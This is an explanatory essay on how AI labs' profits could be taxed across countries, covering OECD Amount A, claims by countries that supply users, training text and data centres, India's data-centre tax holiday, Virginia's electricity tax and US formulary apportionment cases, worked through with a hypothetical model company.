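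Revenue from business subscriptions can be assigned to countries where little of the use takes place. If a firm with staff in ten countries buys €5m of AI services and gives a Dutch billing address, the whole €5m can count as Dutch. For a large customer, the lab has to use information from the customer or the contract on where people use the service. A customer normally counts as large if it is among the lab's 200 biggest and pays more than €20m a year. If the information is missing, the lab divides the revenue according to where all large multinational groups from the customer's home country employ people, rather than where the customer itself does. A German carmaker with nearly all its staff in Germany could therefore be treated as using much of its AI in other countries where German multinationals have staff.

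The rules for selling a model through a cloud company depend on what the cloud company does with it:

| Cloud company's role | Where the revenue should count | If the location is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Resells access to the model unchanged | Where the final customer uses it | Each country's share of world GDP |
| Uses the model as an input to a different service | Where the cloud company uses it | Employee numbers, if the cloud company is a large customer |
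| Licenses the model as intangible property and runs it as a service | Where its customers use the service | Mostly each country's share of world consumer and government spending |

In the first and third cases, a sale to a French firm through Amazon's cloud should count as French revenue for the lab. The OECD's *Pillar One* (2022), an earlier draft of the sourcing rules, says the negotiators wanted different categories to produce similar results, so that less would depend on classification. The dispute over whether a cloud provider's payment is a royalty would therefore matter less here than for withholding tax. If the cloud company only runs an online marketplace and takes a commission, half of that commission counts where the buyer is and half where the seller is, so part of Amazon's commission on a French purchase would count as American revenue.

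The fallback could be important, because labs such as Anthropic sell heavily through partners, which may not want to share details of their customers. Suppose a lab earns $10bn through a reseller that reports no locations. A country with 3% of world GDP would be credited with about $300m of revenue, however much AI its firms bought. The lab would exclude countries where it could not expect sales for legal or documented commercial reasons. Baker McKenzie's *International*, a commentary on the 2022 draft, warned that companies might use these keys more often than the OECD expected. The 2023 draft would let companies use GDP for most online services during an initial transition phase without first looking for better information.

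When a lab rents computing power, the cloud provider's revenue normally counts where the lab uses the service, which may be far from the servers. Revenue from leasing physical equipment counts where the equipment is located. If a lab paid $1bn to lease servers in Host, the owner's revenue would count in Host, but if the lab bought the same capacity as a cloud service, the revenue could count in Home. The draft classifies a contract by its substance, but it is not always clear whether a lab is leasing a server or using a cloud service.

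### Free users, advertisements and data

Free users count under Amount A only if someone else, such as an advertiser, pays. Revenue from advertisements in a chatbot counts in the country where the viewer is, based on the user's profile, the device's location or its internet address. If an advertiser in Home pays to reach people in Populous, the revenue counts in Populous. This rule is the clearest gain for a country with many users who do not subscribe.

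The gain depends on the price of the advertisements. If an advertiser pays one price for viewers everywhere, the lab divides the revenue among countries in proportion to their viewers, so Populous, with 55% of the viewers, would get 55% of the revenue. If the advertiser instead pays for 100 million views at $2 per thousand in Populous and $20 per thousand elsewhere, the 55 million views in Populous bring in $110,000 and the other 45 million bring in $900,000, so Populous gets about 11%. Viewers in poorer countries usually spend less, and advertisers pay less to reach them.

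If a lab sells or licenses user data to another company, the revenue counts in the user's country. But training its own model on people's conversations is not a sale, so it adds nothing to the user's country's share, even if the model later earns billions elsewhere. The 2020 blueprint mentioned the data that users contribute as a reason for taxing digital companies where those users are, according to Kane and Kern, but the final formula counts only revenue.

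### Are 10% and 25% the right numbers?

Neither percentage comes from a theory of how much a market country contributes. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) describes the package as a set of compromises between small and large countries, developing and developed ones, and source and residence countries. During the talks, the revenue threshold rose from €750m in the 2020 blueprint to a final figure more than 26 times as high.

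Amount A is sensitive to both percentages. If the threshold were 15% of revenue instead of 10%, the model company's Amount A would halve to $1.25bn. If the threshold stayed at 10% but market countries got half of the profit above it, as in the simplest version of Richter's partnership, Amount A would double to $5bn.

The 10% line also does not measure rent, the profit above what investors required. Suppose investors put $200bn into the model company and required a return of 10% a year. The whole $20bn of profit would be an ordinary return, but $10bn of it would still count as excess under Amount A. A company with the same sales and profit but only $50bn of capital would have the same Amount A, although $15bn of its profit would be rent. This is a serious flaw for an industry that spends so much on chips and data centres. A line based on capital would be more accurate, but countries would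 have to agree on what a lab's capital is worth.

Supporters can reply that tax rates are political choices too, and that a fixed formula avoids arguments over who created which part of the profit. The OECD's overview of the convention (2023) describes a single tax return, one group company that pays the tax for all the countries, and panels that can make final decisions on disputes. Richter doubts that countries could keep such a system working, because any formula for a whole group needs common rules for measuring profit, and the countries that gain from those rules will block changes. Richter calls unitary taxation "doomed to fail in a world of sovereign states" and would instead split profit between the countries involved in each cross-border transaction.

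Amount A is reciprocal, although another complaint is that it is aimed at American companies. Bunn and Bray, in *The Latest on the Global Tax Agreement*, cite a projection by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that American groups would generate about 70% of the reallocated profit. But a French luxury-goods group that passed the same tests would owe tax in the United States on part of its profit.

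### What poor countries would gain

Populous has 55% of the model company's users and 10% of its sales, and Amount A gives it 1.25% of the profit, or $250m. Taxing that at 25% would raise $62.5m, while a 3% digital services tax on the company's $10bn of sales there would raise $300m. Countries that joined the treaty would have to give up such taxes for all companies, including those too small for Amount A. A market country that joined would therefore collect only VAT and any tax on local operations from a lab that was making losses or had revenue below €20bn.

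The OECD expected developing countries to gain the most as a share of the corporate tax they already collect, a measure that makes modest sums look larger where current revenue is low. The negotiators added several concessions. The minimum local revenue is lower for small economies, the safe harbour does not apply below €50m of local profit, and poor countries should rarely have to give relief from double taxation. Some revenue that companies cannot trace goes to poorer countries by default, but this rule covers physical goods sold through distributors, so it would not apply to AI services.

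Kane and Kern question why only market countries should get the new taxing right. They ask why, if watching a film online creates value for the company that streams it, voting for the policies that make global trade possible does not. They argue that the American proposal to drop the list of industries would weaken the case further, because a company's size and margin do not show how it earned its profit. They would keep Amount A and add an "Amount D", a fixed share of residual profit that developing countries would divide by measures of need rather than by sales.

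If Amount D were 5% of the model company's $10bn of profit above the line, and Populous were the only developing country, it would get another $500m of taxable profit, twice what it gets from Amount A. Companies could not avoid the charge by moving their activities. But Populous would get the same amount if nobody there had ever used the company's products, so Amount D would have to be justified as redistribution between countries rather than as payment for anything Populous's people had supplied.

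## The case for countries that supply data, users and computing power

Amount A allocates profit according to revenue, so Populous gets little credit for having more than half of the model company's users, and Host gets little for having over a third of its data centres. Some governments and scholars would credit such countries directly. They accept the principle behind the present rules, that companies should be taxed where they create value, but argue that the rules miss some of those places. Users, writers of training text and places that host servers all contribute to an AI model, but the case for a taxing right is stronger for some than for others.

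### Users who help to make the product

The best-known argument for users comes from *Corporate tax and the digital economy* (2018), by HM Treasury, the British finance ministry. The ministry considered three complaints about how countries tax digital companies and accepted one, that the rules ignore the value users create. It regarded another, that these companies shift profit to tax havens, as a problem with multinationals in general. The third was that digital companies sell into countries where they have little physical presence. The ministry did not think this undermined the rules if the companies created no value in those countries, so it rejected the usual case for taxing profit where the customers are.

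HM Treasury described four ways users create value. They produce content, such as the photographs and videos that draw other people to a social network. They spend a lot of time on a platform, which helps the company personalise it and collect detailed data. They make the network more useful to everyone else on it. And they strengthen the brand, for example by rating sellers so that buyers know whom to trust. Unlike a shop's customers, a social network's users do work that a publisher would once have paid staff to do.

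A retailer learns what to stock from loyalty cards, and a machinery maker improves its products with data from machines it has sold, but HM Treasury did not think collecting such data was enough reason for Britain to tax their profit. It considered user participation most important for social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and online marketplaces, and least important for online retailers and sellers of software or hardware. It left businesses based on AI for later study.

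A chatbot falls between these groups. Its answers come from the model rather than from other users, and a subscriber gains nothing directly when more people join. A firm that pays for access and does not let the lab train on its data is much like any other buyer of software. But HM Treasury also noted that a search engine gets better for everyone by learning from each person's searches, and a lab that trains on conversations and ratings improves its model similarly. A country's claim could then depend on whether its users had opted out of training, which OpenAI's terms allow European consumers to do.

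Under HM Treasury's plan, companies that do routine work for the group would keep their arm's-length return. A fixed percentage of the residual profit would then go to the countries where the users are, if the number of users and the revenue from them passed a threshold. HM Treasury doubted that anyone could measure user-created value directly, so it intended the percentage as an approximation. The percentage could be higher for a social network than for a service whose users are more passive. Countries would have to amend three articles of the OECD's model treaty, on permanent establishments, business profits and dealings within a group.

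The last step makes the plan less generous to poor countries. HM Treasury thought counting users would be misleading, since some are richer or more active than others, so it preferred to divide the money in proportion to the revenue each country's users bring in. If the model company set aside $2bn for user countries, Populous, with 55% of the users and 10% of the sales, would get $1.1bn by number of users but only $200m by revenue. For a chatbot without advertisements, the result would be close to Amount A, although HM Treasury had begun by rejecting a claim based on sales.

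Another version of the argument treats users as a workforce. In *Tax's Digital Labor Dilemma*, the legal scholar Parsons (2022) points out that existing principles let a source country tax income from producing goods and services there, but not income from selling to consumers there. In 2021 about 90% of Facebook's daily users lived outside the United States and Canada, and users uploaded more than 300 million photographs a day. If these "digital laborers" are producing something, their countries could tax the related income on the same principle that applies to other work. Parsons prefers this to Amount A and digital services taxes, which direct revenue to the countries where consumption takes place and cover only some companies.

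Comparing users to workers supports a smaller claim to profits than it might seem to. If a lab pays a freelance translator in Kenya, Kenya can tax the translator's pay, but hiring the translator does not normally give the lab a permanent establishment there. Users have no pay to tax, but they give up data in return for a service, which Aslam and Shah call "digital barter". One could therefore treat the cost of the service as the user's wage. If Populous had 500 million users and the company spent $5 a year on each, a routine return of 8% on that $2.5bn would be $200m. Dividing the company's whole profit among countries by number of users would give Populous $11bn. To justify anything like that sum, users would have to earn a share of the residual profit, as researchers do.

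It is also hard to say which companies have users of this kind. Aslam and Shah think there is a plausible case for taxing the value that users generate, but they advise against limiting the tax to a few types of business. They note that companies have kept customer lists and run loyalty schemes since the late 1800s, and that thermostats, vacuum cleaners and cars now send data to their makers. If user data is an input to production, it is an input for almost every company, so a tax on social networks alone would be arbitrary.

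HM Treasury's distinction between active participation and passive collection is one reply. It separates a social network from a supermarket reasonably well, but works less well for products that learn from their users' data. A carmaker might train self-driving software on recordings of its customers' journeys. The drivers are passive, yet their recordings could matter more to the product than an occasional post matters to a social network. Treating all businesses alike, as Aslam and Shah suggest, would remove the arbitrary line, but it would also extend a rule for a few digital companies to most of the economy. Any country where people drive German cars could then claim some of the carmakers' profit.

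The OECD consulted in 2019 on a user participation proposal for social media, search engines and marketplaces, alongside two broader proposals. *New rationales for taxing the digital economy* (2025), a study of the comment letters the OECD received in 2017 and 2019, found that only 41 of the 265 supported allocating some profit according to users. The letters came from whoever chose to write, so they are weak evidence of what governments or the public wanted. But the OECD later dropped the idea from Amount A.

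Britain did the most to promote this argument and still relies on it at home. HM Treasury's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) defends the country's 2% tax on the revenue of search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, arguing that they derive value from British users. The tax raised £808m in 2024–25. Baker McKenzie criticised the Treasury for not asking whether the original justification still held after five years. The tax does not cover ordinary chatbot subscriptions, so Britain does not yet apply the argument to much of what AI labs sell.

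### Training text as a national contribution

Users at least have a relationship with the company, but someone whose writing helped to train a model may never have used that model. Latif (2024), a research fellow at Warwick Law School, makes the broadest claim for these people's countries in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda*. Latif argues that countries of the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often supply the data and skilled people behind AI without getting a fair share of the profit.

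Latif compares the data to the raw materials that colonial powers took from Africa, with the profits going abroad instead of into local development. Latif also cites Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall's work on "knowledge predation", their term for large technology companies extracting data and insights from firms and research institutions in the Global South. These companies often hold the resulting patents and trade secrets in low-tax countries.

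Latif addressed the article to a United Nations committee on international tax cooperation and suggests several new rules. "Data-source taxation" would let countries tax AI profits according to where the data and insights came from. "AI-enabled permanent establishments" would give countries nexus, the connection they need to tax a company, based on its digital presence and engagement with users. Multinationals, which already report some financial information country by country, would also have to report where they collect data, process it and develop AI. Latif does not propose a rate or a formula.

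Oil-producing countries tax crude oil even though it needs refining. So the objection that data can't be compared to a raw material because it is worthless until someone processes it, a view that Aslam and Shah attribute to some countries and companies, is not very persuasive. A better objection is that a government can keep its oil in the ground until a company agrees to pay, whereas anyone can copy text once people have put it on the public web. Their government usually has no say, so it has little bargaining power over the price.

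The argument for counting already public text as something a country supplies resembles an argument for the present rules, that a country deserves the tax on a technology if it paid for the workforce and infrastructure behind it. Kenya also pays for schools, universities and courts, and a lab that wants its model to write good Swahili needs text by people who were taught in those schools. If public spending on engineers' education gives one country a claim to the tax, public spending on writers' education should give another country at least a small claim.

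But countries do not normally tax what foreigners learn from published work. An American engineer who learned mathematics from a French textbook owes France no tax on later earnings. The publisher sold the book, France taxed the publisher's profit, and the knowledge was then free to use. Text is also hard to assign to a country, because Spanish text may come from Mexico, Spain or Texas, and its author may since have moved. This is partly a problem of counting, but it also shows that individual people made the contribution and that their country's part was indirect.

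The claim is stronger when the state holds the data. A government that owns a broadcaster's archive or a set of anonymised hospital records can sell a lab a licence to use it, without any change to tax treaties. The claim is also stronger for chatbot conversations than for old web pages, because the lab collects the conversations from people in a known place under a continuing agreement. The claim based on conversations is therefore a version of the argument about users.

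### Paying the authors instead

Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that in many cases the people behind the training data neither agreed to its use nor received payment or credit. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 240 billion unique tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, and Meta's later Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of copyrighted books, but the court held that training on them was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

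Creators have responded by looking for ways to charge for their work. Some license it directly, while others are exploring data unions, which bargain on behalf of many contributors, or trusts, which manage rights for them. The country where an author lives could also normally tax these fees as ordinary income.

Licensing would send money to authors first, while a tax on the lab's profit would send it to the treasury. If the model company paid $1bn a year for its training text, divided according to where the text came from, authors in Populous would receive $200m. At an income tax rate of 15%, they would pay $30m to Populous and keep the rest. If countries instead divided the company's whole profit by the source of its training text, Populous could tax $4bn of it. At 25% it would collect $1bn, and the authors would receive nothing unless the government chose to pay them. The licence fee is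 invented, and a different fee would change the size of the gap but not who is paid first.

Licensing is the better remedy for an author whose work the lab can identify. It also avoids the question of which country a text belongs to, because the fee goes to a person. But it works badly for the millions of people who wrote forum posts, reviews and comments. A fee of $1bn divided among 100 million writers would be $10 each, and much of that could go on finding and paying them. Publishers with large catalogues would have far more bargaining power. Where courts hold that training is fair use, a lab needs a licence only for text it cannot otherwise get lawfully.

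A tax could raise money for people who are too numerous to pay individually. Faivre and Cen, for example, suggest that governments could direct revenue back to groups such as creators. But this would work equally well if the lab's country of residence charged the tax and shared the proceeds, so it does not by itself show that the writers' country should have the right to tax.

Bowler Smith and Le (2026), in *Beyond Property*, compare Australia, New Zealand, Britain, the United States and the European Union, and propose that tax law should look at valuable rights in data without first having to decide whether data is property. This would suit a hospital that sells access to its records, or a website whose contract limits what others may do with its content, because each holds a right that a lab is willing to pay for. But there would be little to tax in text that anyone may lawfully copy, because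 the lab does not need to buy a right from anyone.

Latif's point about labour raises fewer legal difficulties. If a lab hires a Kenyan company to label images or rate a model's answers, Kenya can tax the company's profit and its workers' wages. The likely complaint is that both are low, because the contractor, like a support office, earns a small margin however successful the model becomes. Extra training data can be worth much more than it cost to produce, but the lab keeps that gain.

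### When a server gives a country nexus

A server, unlike a text, is always in one particular country. A foreign company can therefore have a permanent establishment in a room of servers where it has no employees, provided the room is at its disposal. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026) write in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, a legal commentary on changes to Indian tax law, that a permanent establishment could arise if the company exercises significant control or supervision over the servers, or if it has them at its disposal for the core functions that earn its income. Answering paying customers' requests is clearly such a function for an AI company.

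Renting ordinary cloud capacity usually does not meet this test. The lab buys a quantity of computing, while the cloud provider owns the building, employs the technicians, decides which machines do the work and may move the work to another building overnight. The lab has a right to a service but no place of its own, much as a shop that sends parcels by courier has no place of business at the courier's depot.

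The answer is less certain when a provider builds a data centre for one lab. The lab may be the site's only customer, and its engineers may choose the chips, configure the machines from abroad and decide what runs on them. The contract may call this a cloud service, but a tax authority could argue that the lab controls the site as much as a tenant would.

Some governments may bring about the same result by law. Data localisation rules require companies to keep certain data, or the machines that process it, inside the country. A Fortune opinion article (2026) reports that Indonesia and Vietnam routinely propose sweeping rules of this kind, and that South Korea requires its public agencies to use cloud services that store data locally. Bowler Smith and Le (2026), in *Data Localization as Tax Nexus*, study Vietnam, Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and conclude that such rules can create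 a permanent establishment if a foreign AI company has to set up dedicated machines that it controls for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). They propose a "control and co-location" test to distinguish this from ordinary hosting.

Nexus alone would bring these countries little money. Bowler Smith and Le would give the host a routine return for running the machines and leave the remaining profit to the places where the model was developed and its data curated. On machines that cost $100m a year, a 20% tax on an 8% return would raise $1.6m. The company might also pay tax twice on the same income if its residence country disagreed with the host about the permanent establishment. Bowler Smith and Le therefore recommend better ways to settle disputes and safe harbours, which are simple conditions that let a company be sure of its tax treatment.

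### Whether computing power earns a share of the residual

To claim more than the routine return, a host country would have to show that its contribution is hard to replace. Computing power is one of a lab's largest costs, and a country needs spare electricity, land and grid connections to supply it. Formulas for apportioning profit have long counted property, which includes data centres. The host also bears costs that the company may not cover. Faivre and Cen report that the electricity company AEP Ohio told household customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

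The difficulty is that the host sells electricity and land at a price, and the company can often buy them elsewhere. The Shapley value, which Richter uses to divide profit between cooperating countries, gives an idea of how much this matters. It takes every order in which the partners could join the project and averages what each one adds on joining. If there are *n* interchangeable hosts and Home needs only one of them, Home adds the whole profit unless it joins first, so

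Home's share = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

each host's share = 1 ÷ [*n* × (*n* + 1)]

With a second possible host, Home's share rises from half to two-thirds and each host gets a sixth. With ten possible hosts, Home gets 91% and each host less than 1%. Few places are interchangeable, and a country with plenty of cheap power during a shortage would get a larger share. But a host's claim on the residual weakens with every other country that could replace it.

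A share for computing power would also give companies a reason to move data centres to countries with lower taxes. Suppose countries apportioned a third of the model company's profit by the location of its data-centre capacity, and Host taxed profit at 30% while a neighbour taxed it at 10%. Moving a tenth of the company's worldwide capacity from Host to the neighbour would shift $667m of taxable profit and save about $133m a year. A country's training text and users are much harder to relocate.

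A host country could reply that its residents should not pay higher electricity bills for a foreign company's benefit. That is a good reason to make data centres pay the full cost of their power. But that cost would be the same whether the lab made a profit or a loss, so it does not justify a share of the profit.

### India's tax holiday

India is an example of how governments respond to this competition. Its 2026–27 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from services they supply worldwide using Indian data centres. It did so even though India might be expected to support claims like those of both Populous and Host, since it has a very large population of potential users and a fast-growing data centre industry. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a government explainer, says that countries are competing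 for data centre projects. It puts investment already under way in India at nearly $70bn, with another $90bn announced.

To qualify for the exemption, the foreign company must buy its capacity from an Indian company, must not own or operate the physical infrastructure, and must sell to users in India through an Indian reseller. India still taxes the data centre company and the reseller. If the data centre company belongs to the same group as its foreign customer, the tax authority will accept a profit of 15% on cost without detailed checks. A company that spends $1bn a year running a data centre would report $150m of profit, nearly twice what it would report at the 8% used earlier.

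In August 2026 India made the exemption easier to get. The original rules required the government to approve, or "notify", both the foreign company and the data centre. According to Financial Express' *A silent resolve in tax policy* (2026), this revived memories of the "license raj", India's old system of business permits. The government removed the requirement and allowed Indian companies to lease data centres as well as own them. Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026) reported that Parliament passed the changes on 10 August and the president approved them a week later.

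How much India gave up depends on what it could have taxed without the exemption. A foreign company that only rents capacity would usually have had no permanent establishment, so the exemption largely removes doubt about whether it would be taxed. Business Today's *Govt clarifies data centre tax holiday, sets conditions for foreign cloud firms* (2026) reports that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon had long worried that using Indian data centres would create a taxable presence. Dani and colleagues warn that a foreign company with significant control over the servers could still have a permanent establishment and lose the exemption. It could also acquire one through a reseller that regularly concludes contracts on its behalf, or by sending its own employees to work for the reseller.

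India's larger concession is the revenue it may give up in the future. If other countries agreed to give hosts a share of the residual, India would have to break a promise that runs to 2047 before it could collect its share from these companies. A common formula would not end competition among hosts either, since any host could set a tax rate of zero on the profit allocated to it.

### Virginia's electricity tax

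The American state of Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has chosen a different tax. Since 1 July 2026 data centres there have paid 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. The tax runs for two years and is capped at $600m a year, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the state will refund any excess.

The tax was a compromise. Democrats in the state senate wanted more money from the industry, E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reported. But the governor, Abigail Spanberger, opposed ending a sales tax exemption for data centre equipment before 2035. One concern was that ending it early could damage the state's reputation among investors, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*. Virginia kept the exemption and now taxes the data centres' power.

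A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would pay about $9.6m. The state's revenue reaches its annual cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Growth beyond that brings the state no extra money, and the refunds lower the effective rate.

A country could do the same without proving that a foreign lab had a permanent establishment. The company that runs the data centre pays the tax and can pass some of it on to the lab through higher prices. Electricity meters already record what each site uses. Faivre and Cen note that separating AI from other computing is much harder, a problem Virginia avoids by taxing data centres regardless of what they are used for. They also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

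If the model company's data centres in Host drew an average of 2 gigawatts, an electricity tax at Virginia's rate would raise about $193m a year. A 25% tax on the $0.8bn of routine profit that Host can already tax would raise $200m, and Host could collect both. Unlike a share of the residual, the electricity tax would raise the same amount regardless of the company's profit. That may be an advantage for a country worried mainly about its grid.

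### Combining the three claims

The model company's figures show how much each country's share of the profit depends on which contribution countries choose to reward. The table divides the company's whole $20bn profit under the present rules, then by users alone, by training text alone and by data centres alone. The last row weights these three factors equally.

| Taxable profit ($bn) | Home | Market | Host | Populous |
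|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 18 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Users only | 3 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Training text only | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Data centres only | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Populous has 55% of the users, 20% of the training text and none of the data centres, an average of 25%, which gives it $5bn. Host and Populous would both gain from such a formula, but they would disagree about the weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight from data centres to users would give Populous another $1.1bn and cost Host $0.6bn. The factors also overlap, because a conversation that the lab trains on could count as both use and training text.

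A formula with only these factors allocates no profit for research or investment. Home keeps $8bn because it also has many users, writers and data centres. If all the researchers worked in a small country with 1% of each factor, that country could tax only $200m. HM Treasury avoided this problem by giving user countries only part of the residual, and countries could likewise apply a combined formula to only part of it.

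Equal weights on the three factors would give Populous $625m of the $2.5bn that Amount A moves, instead of $250m, and Host $375m instead of $125m, while Market would get $500m instead of $1.125bn. Home would receive $1bn either way, because its 40% of sales equals its average share of the three factors. Home would therefore lose the same amount under both rules, so the dispute would be between Market and the two countries that supply the users and the data centres.

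## The case for one formula, and what US states learned from using one

If a formula covers only part of a group's profit, as Amount A does, tax authorities must still divide the rest under the arm's-length principle. They would have to price the dealings between a lab and its subsidiaries and decide which company controls the risks. Supporters of unitary taxation would avoid this work by dividing the group's whole worldwide profit according to things an auditor can check, such as where the staff, buildings and customers are.

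The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, is one of the main supporters of using one formula. In *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world*, written for the network, Schultz and Cobham call the arm's-length principle a fiction. A multinational tries to maximise the profit of the whole group and gives investors a single set of accounts, so its subsidiaries do not bargain with each other as strangers would. Pricing their dealings as if they did also causes long disputes. At the end of 2024, cases about transfer pricing and the attribution of profit made up more than half of those that tax authorities were still trying to settle with their counterparts abroad. Such cases took almost 31 months on average.

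A single formula suits an AI lab in some ways. The formula does not depend on who controls risk, so tax authorities would not have to decide that when an AI system runs part of the business. Moving a few dozen senior people to a low-tax country would shift little profit, unless the formula gave a large weight to payroll and those people accounted for most of the lab's pay.

Countries would also share losses, which answers one objection to taxing profit where the customers are. If the model company lost $5bn under a formula that counted only sales, no country would collect profit tax for that year, and Market would have a loss of $2.25bn to set against its share of later profits. But Market and Host would lose the small, steady revenue they now get even in a bad year.

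The method's weakness is that the factors an auditor can check may not be the ones that produced the profit. Suppose 200 researchers in Home build a model and 2,000 people in Market answer customers' emails. Counting employees credits Market with ten times as much labour as Home. If the researchers earn $5m each and the support staff $50,000, counting pay credits Home with ten times as much as Market. Neither figure measures how much of the profit came from the model's design.

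Governments have been wary of a full formula. In 1999 Joann Weiner, a US Treasury economist, reviewed the American states' experience and concluded that it would be "premature" to abandon the arm's-length standard for a global formula. Tax Notes published her paper as *OTA Paper Considers States' Experience Regarding Formula Apportionment*. Twenty years later the OECD considered a global formula. Grinberg (2020), in *Formulating the International Tax Debate*, writes that most governments would not support it, although all three proposals that went forward used a formula for a significant part of the profit.

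### Choosing the factors

Supporters agree more on the method than on the factors. Schultz and Cobham's main formula gives equal weight to sales, counted where the customer is, and number of employees. The European Commission's plan for a common corporate tax base, which EU governments never adopted, gave a third each to sales, employment and tangible assets, and split the employment part equally between headcount and payroll. In a 2007 plan from The Hamilton Project, an American policy programme, Reuven Avi-Yonah and Kimberly Clausing proposed using only sales, so that if a fifth of a group's worldwide sales went to US customers, the United States would tax a fifth of its worldwide profit. Canadian provinces already divide corporate profit among themselves, giving equal weight to payroll and sales.

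These formulas leave out patents, software and trained models, because valuing them would bring back the problem the formula's supporters want to avoid. In an EU Tax Observatory note, *Revisiting Formulary Apportionment in the UN Tax Negotiations*, Delpeuch, Laffitte and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers' wages and the laboratories where they work already reflect part of these assets' value.

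Schultz and Cobham also leave tangible assets out of their main formula. These assets matter less in service industries and are hard to value consistently, and giving them weight could discourage investment in countries with higher tax rates.

The choice makes a large difference to the model company's four countries. The table divides the whole $20bn profit, using data centres as a proxy for all tangible assets.

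| Taxable profit ($bn) | Home | Market | Host | Populous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 18 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sales, payroll and data centres equally | 11.67 | 4.67 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Half sales, half payroll | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Half sales, a quarter payroll, a quarter data centres | 10.75 | 5.75 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Sales alone | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Home loses at least a third of its present tax base under every formula. Host does best when data centres count, and Market and Populous do best with sales alone. Delpeuch and colleagues likewise expect that real countries with large consumer markets tend to favour sales, while exporters tend to favour payroll or assets. If each of the four countries applied the factor that favours it most to the whole profit, Home would claim $16bn by payroll, Host $7bn by data centres, and Market and Populous $9bn and $2bn by sales. Together they would claim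 $34bn, or 170% of the profit.

Populous gets little from the traditional factors because most of its people use the service without paying. Delpeuch and colleagues acknowledge that even sales may be a poor guide for digital services, where activity may have more to do with users' engagement and data.

Headcount could help a country like Populous if it included contractors. Suppose the model company has 50,000 employees, spread among Home, Market and Host in the same proportions as its payroll, and pays another 50,000 people in Populous $6,000 a year each to rate its models' answers. With half the weight on sales and half on headcount, Populous would get $6bn. With payroll instead of headcount, it would get only about $1.2bn, because the raters' pay would be about 2% of the total. If the raters worked for an outside firm and did not count, it would get $1bn. Schultz and Cobham note that the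 European plan would have counted people who did similar work to employees, and that the company reports tax authorities already receive may include some contractors. A formula could therefore do more than transfer pricing for the countries where this work is done, but only if it defined employees broadly.

### The 1957 model law

American states have divided company profits by formula for decades. They adopted the method because many people thought it impractical to account separately for a business that operated across state lines, according to The Hamilton Project. But states used different formulas, and in 1957 a national body that drafts model laws for them proposed a common one, the Uniform Division of Income for Tax Purposes Act. It gives the three factors equal weight:

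state's share of profit = (property share + payroll share + sales share) ÷ 3

Payroll generally counts where employees work, and sales of goods count where the buyer receives them. Property includes land, buildings and equipment. Owned equipment counts at its original cost, and rented equipment at eight times the yearly rent.

The rule on rent could determine whether an AI company is counted as having much property. A lab that leases servers for $1bn a year would be counted as having $8bn of property where the servers stand. If it bought the same capacity as a cloud service, it would normally be counted as having none, because it would not be renting any particular machine. The servers would then count as the cloud provider's property and help determine how the provider's profit is divided. Since labs buy much of their computing from cloud companies, a formula that copied this definition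 would more often give host countries a share of Microsoft's or Amazon's profit than of the lab's.

A state also needs nexus, a sufficient connection to the company, before it can apply the formula. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) explains that having employees or property in a state is enough, but only soliciting orders there is not. Sales to a state without nexus can produce "nowhere income", which no state taxes. Some states respond with a throwback rule, which counts such sales in the state the company sells from. Others have used a throwout rule, which removes the sales from the company's total and so increases every other state's share.

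The same gap could open between countries. If they divided the model company's profit by sales alone, and Populous could tax only companies with staff or an office there, the $2bn assigned to Populous would go untaxed because the company has neither. A throwback rule would give the $2bn to Home, bringing its total to $10bn. A throwout rule would divide it among the other three countries, bringing Home to about $8.9bn, Market to $10bn and Host to $1.1bn. Populous would get nothing either way, so a sales factor helps a country like Populous only if having customers there is enough to give it the right to tax. For this reason, Schultz and Cobham oppose making that right depend on physical presence.

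### What the Supreme Court allowed

The model law did not bind the states, and Iowa kept a formula that used only sales. Moorman, which made animal feed in Illinois and sold some of it in Iowa, challenged that formula, partly because it led to double taxation when Illinois used all three factors. If a company has all its property and staff in Illinois and makes a fifth of its sales in Iowa and the rest in Illinois, Iowa taxes 20% of its profit and Illinois taxes 93%, so the company pays tax on 113% of its profit.

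In *Moorman Mfg. Co. v. Bair* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Iowa's formula by six votes to three. A company could defeat a formula by proving that it assigned a state a share of its income out of all proportion to the business it did there, and Moorman had not proved this. The majority thought that requiring all states to use the same formula would need "extensive judicial lawmaking", in the words of the Court's summary of the decision, and left the choice to Congress, which has never imposed a single formula.

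Five years later the court considered profit earned abroad. California applied the three-factor formula to the worldwide profit of any unitary business, meaning a group whose parts depend on and contribute to each other. Container Corporation, a packaging maker based in Illinois, objected to including its foreign subsidiaries' profit. It argued that wages were lower abroad, so the payroll factor gave California too much of the profit.

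In *Container Corporation of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's method, accepting that any formula would be somewhat inaccurate. The Court set out two tests that still apply. Internal consistency requires that if every state used the same formula, together they could not tax more than 100% of a company's profit. External consistency requires that the factors in the formula reasonably reflect how the company earns its income. Iowa's formula passes the first test because sales shares add up to 100%, and Illinois's formula passes it too. The tests still allow the two states to tax 113% of a company's profit between them.

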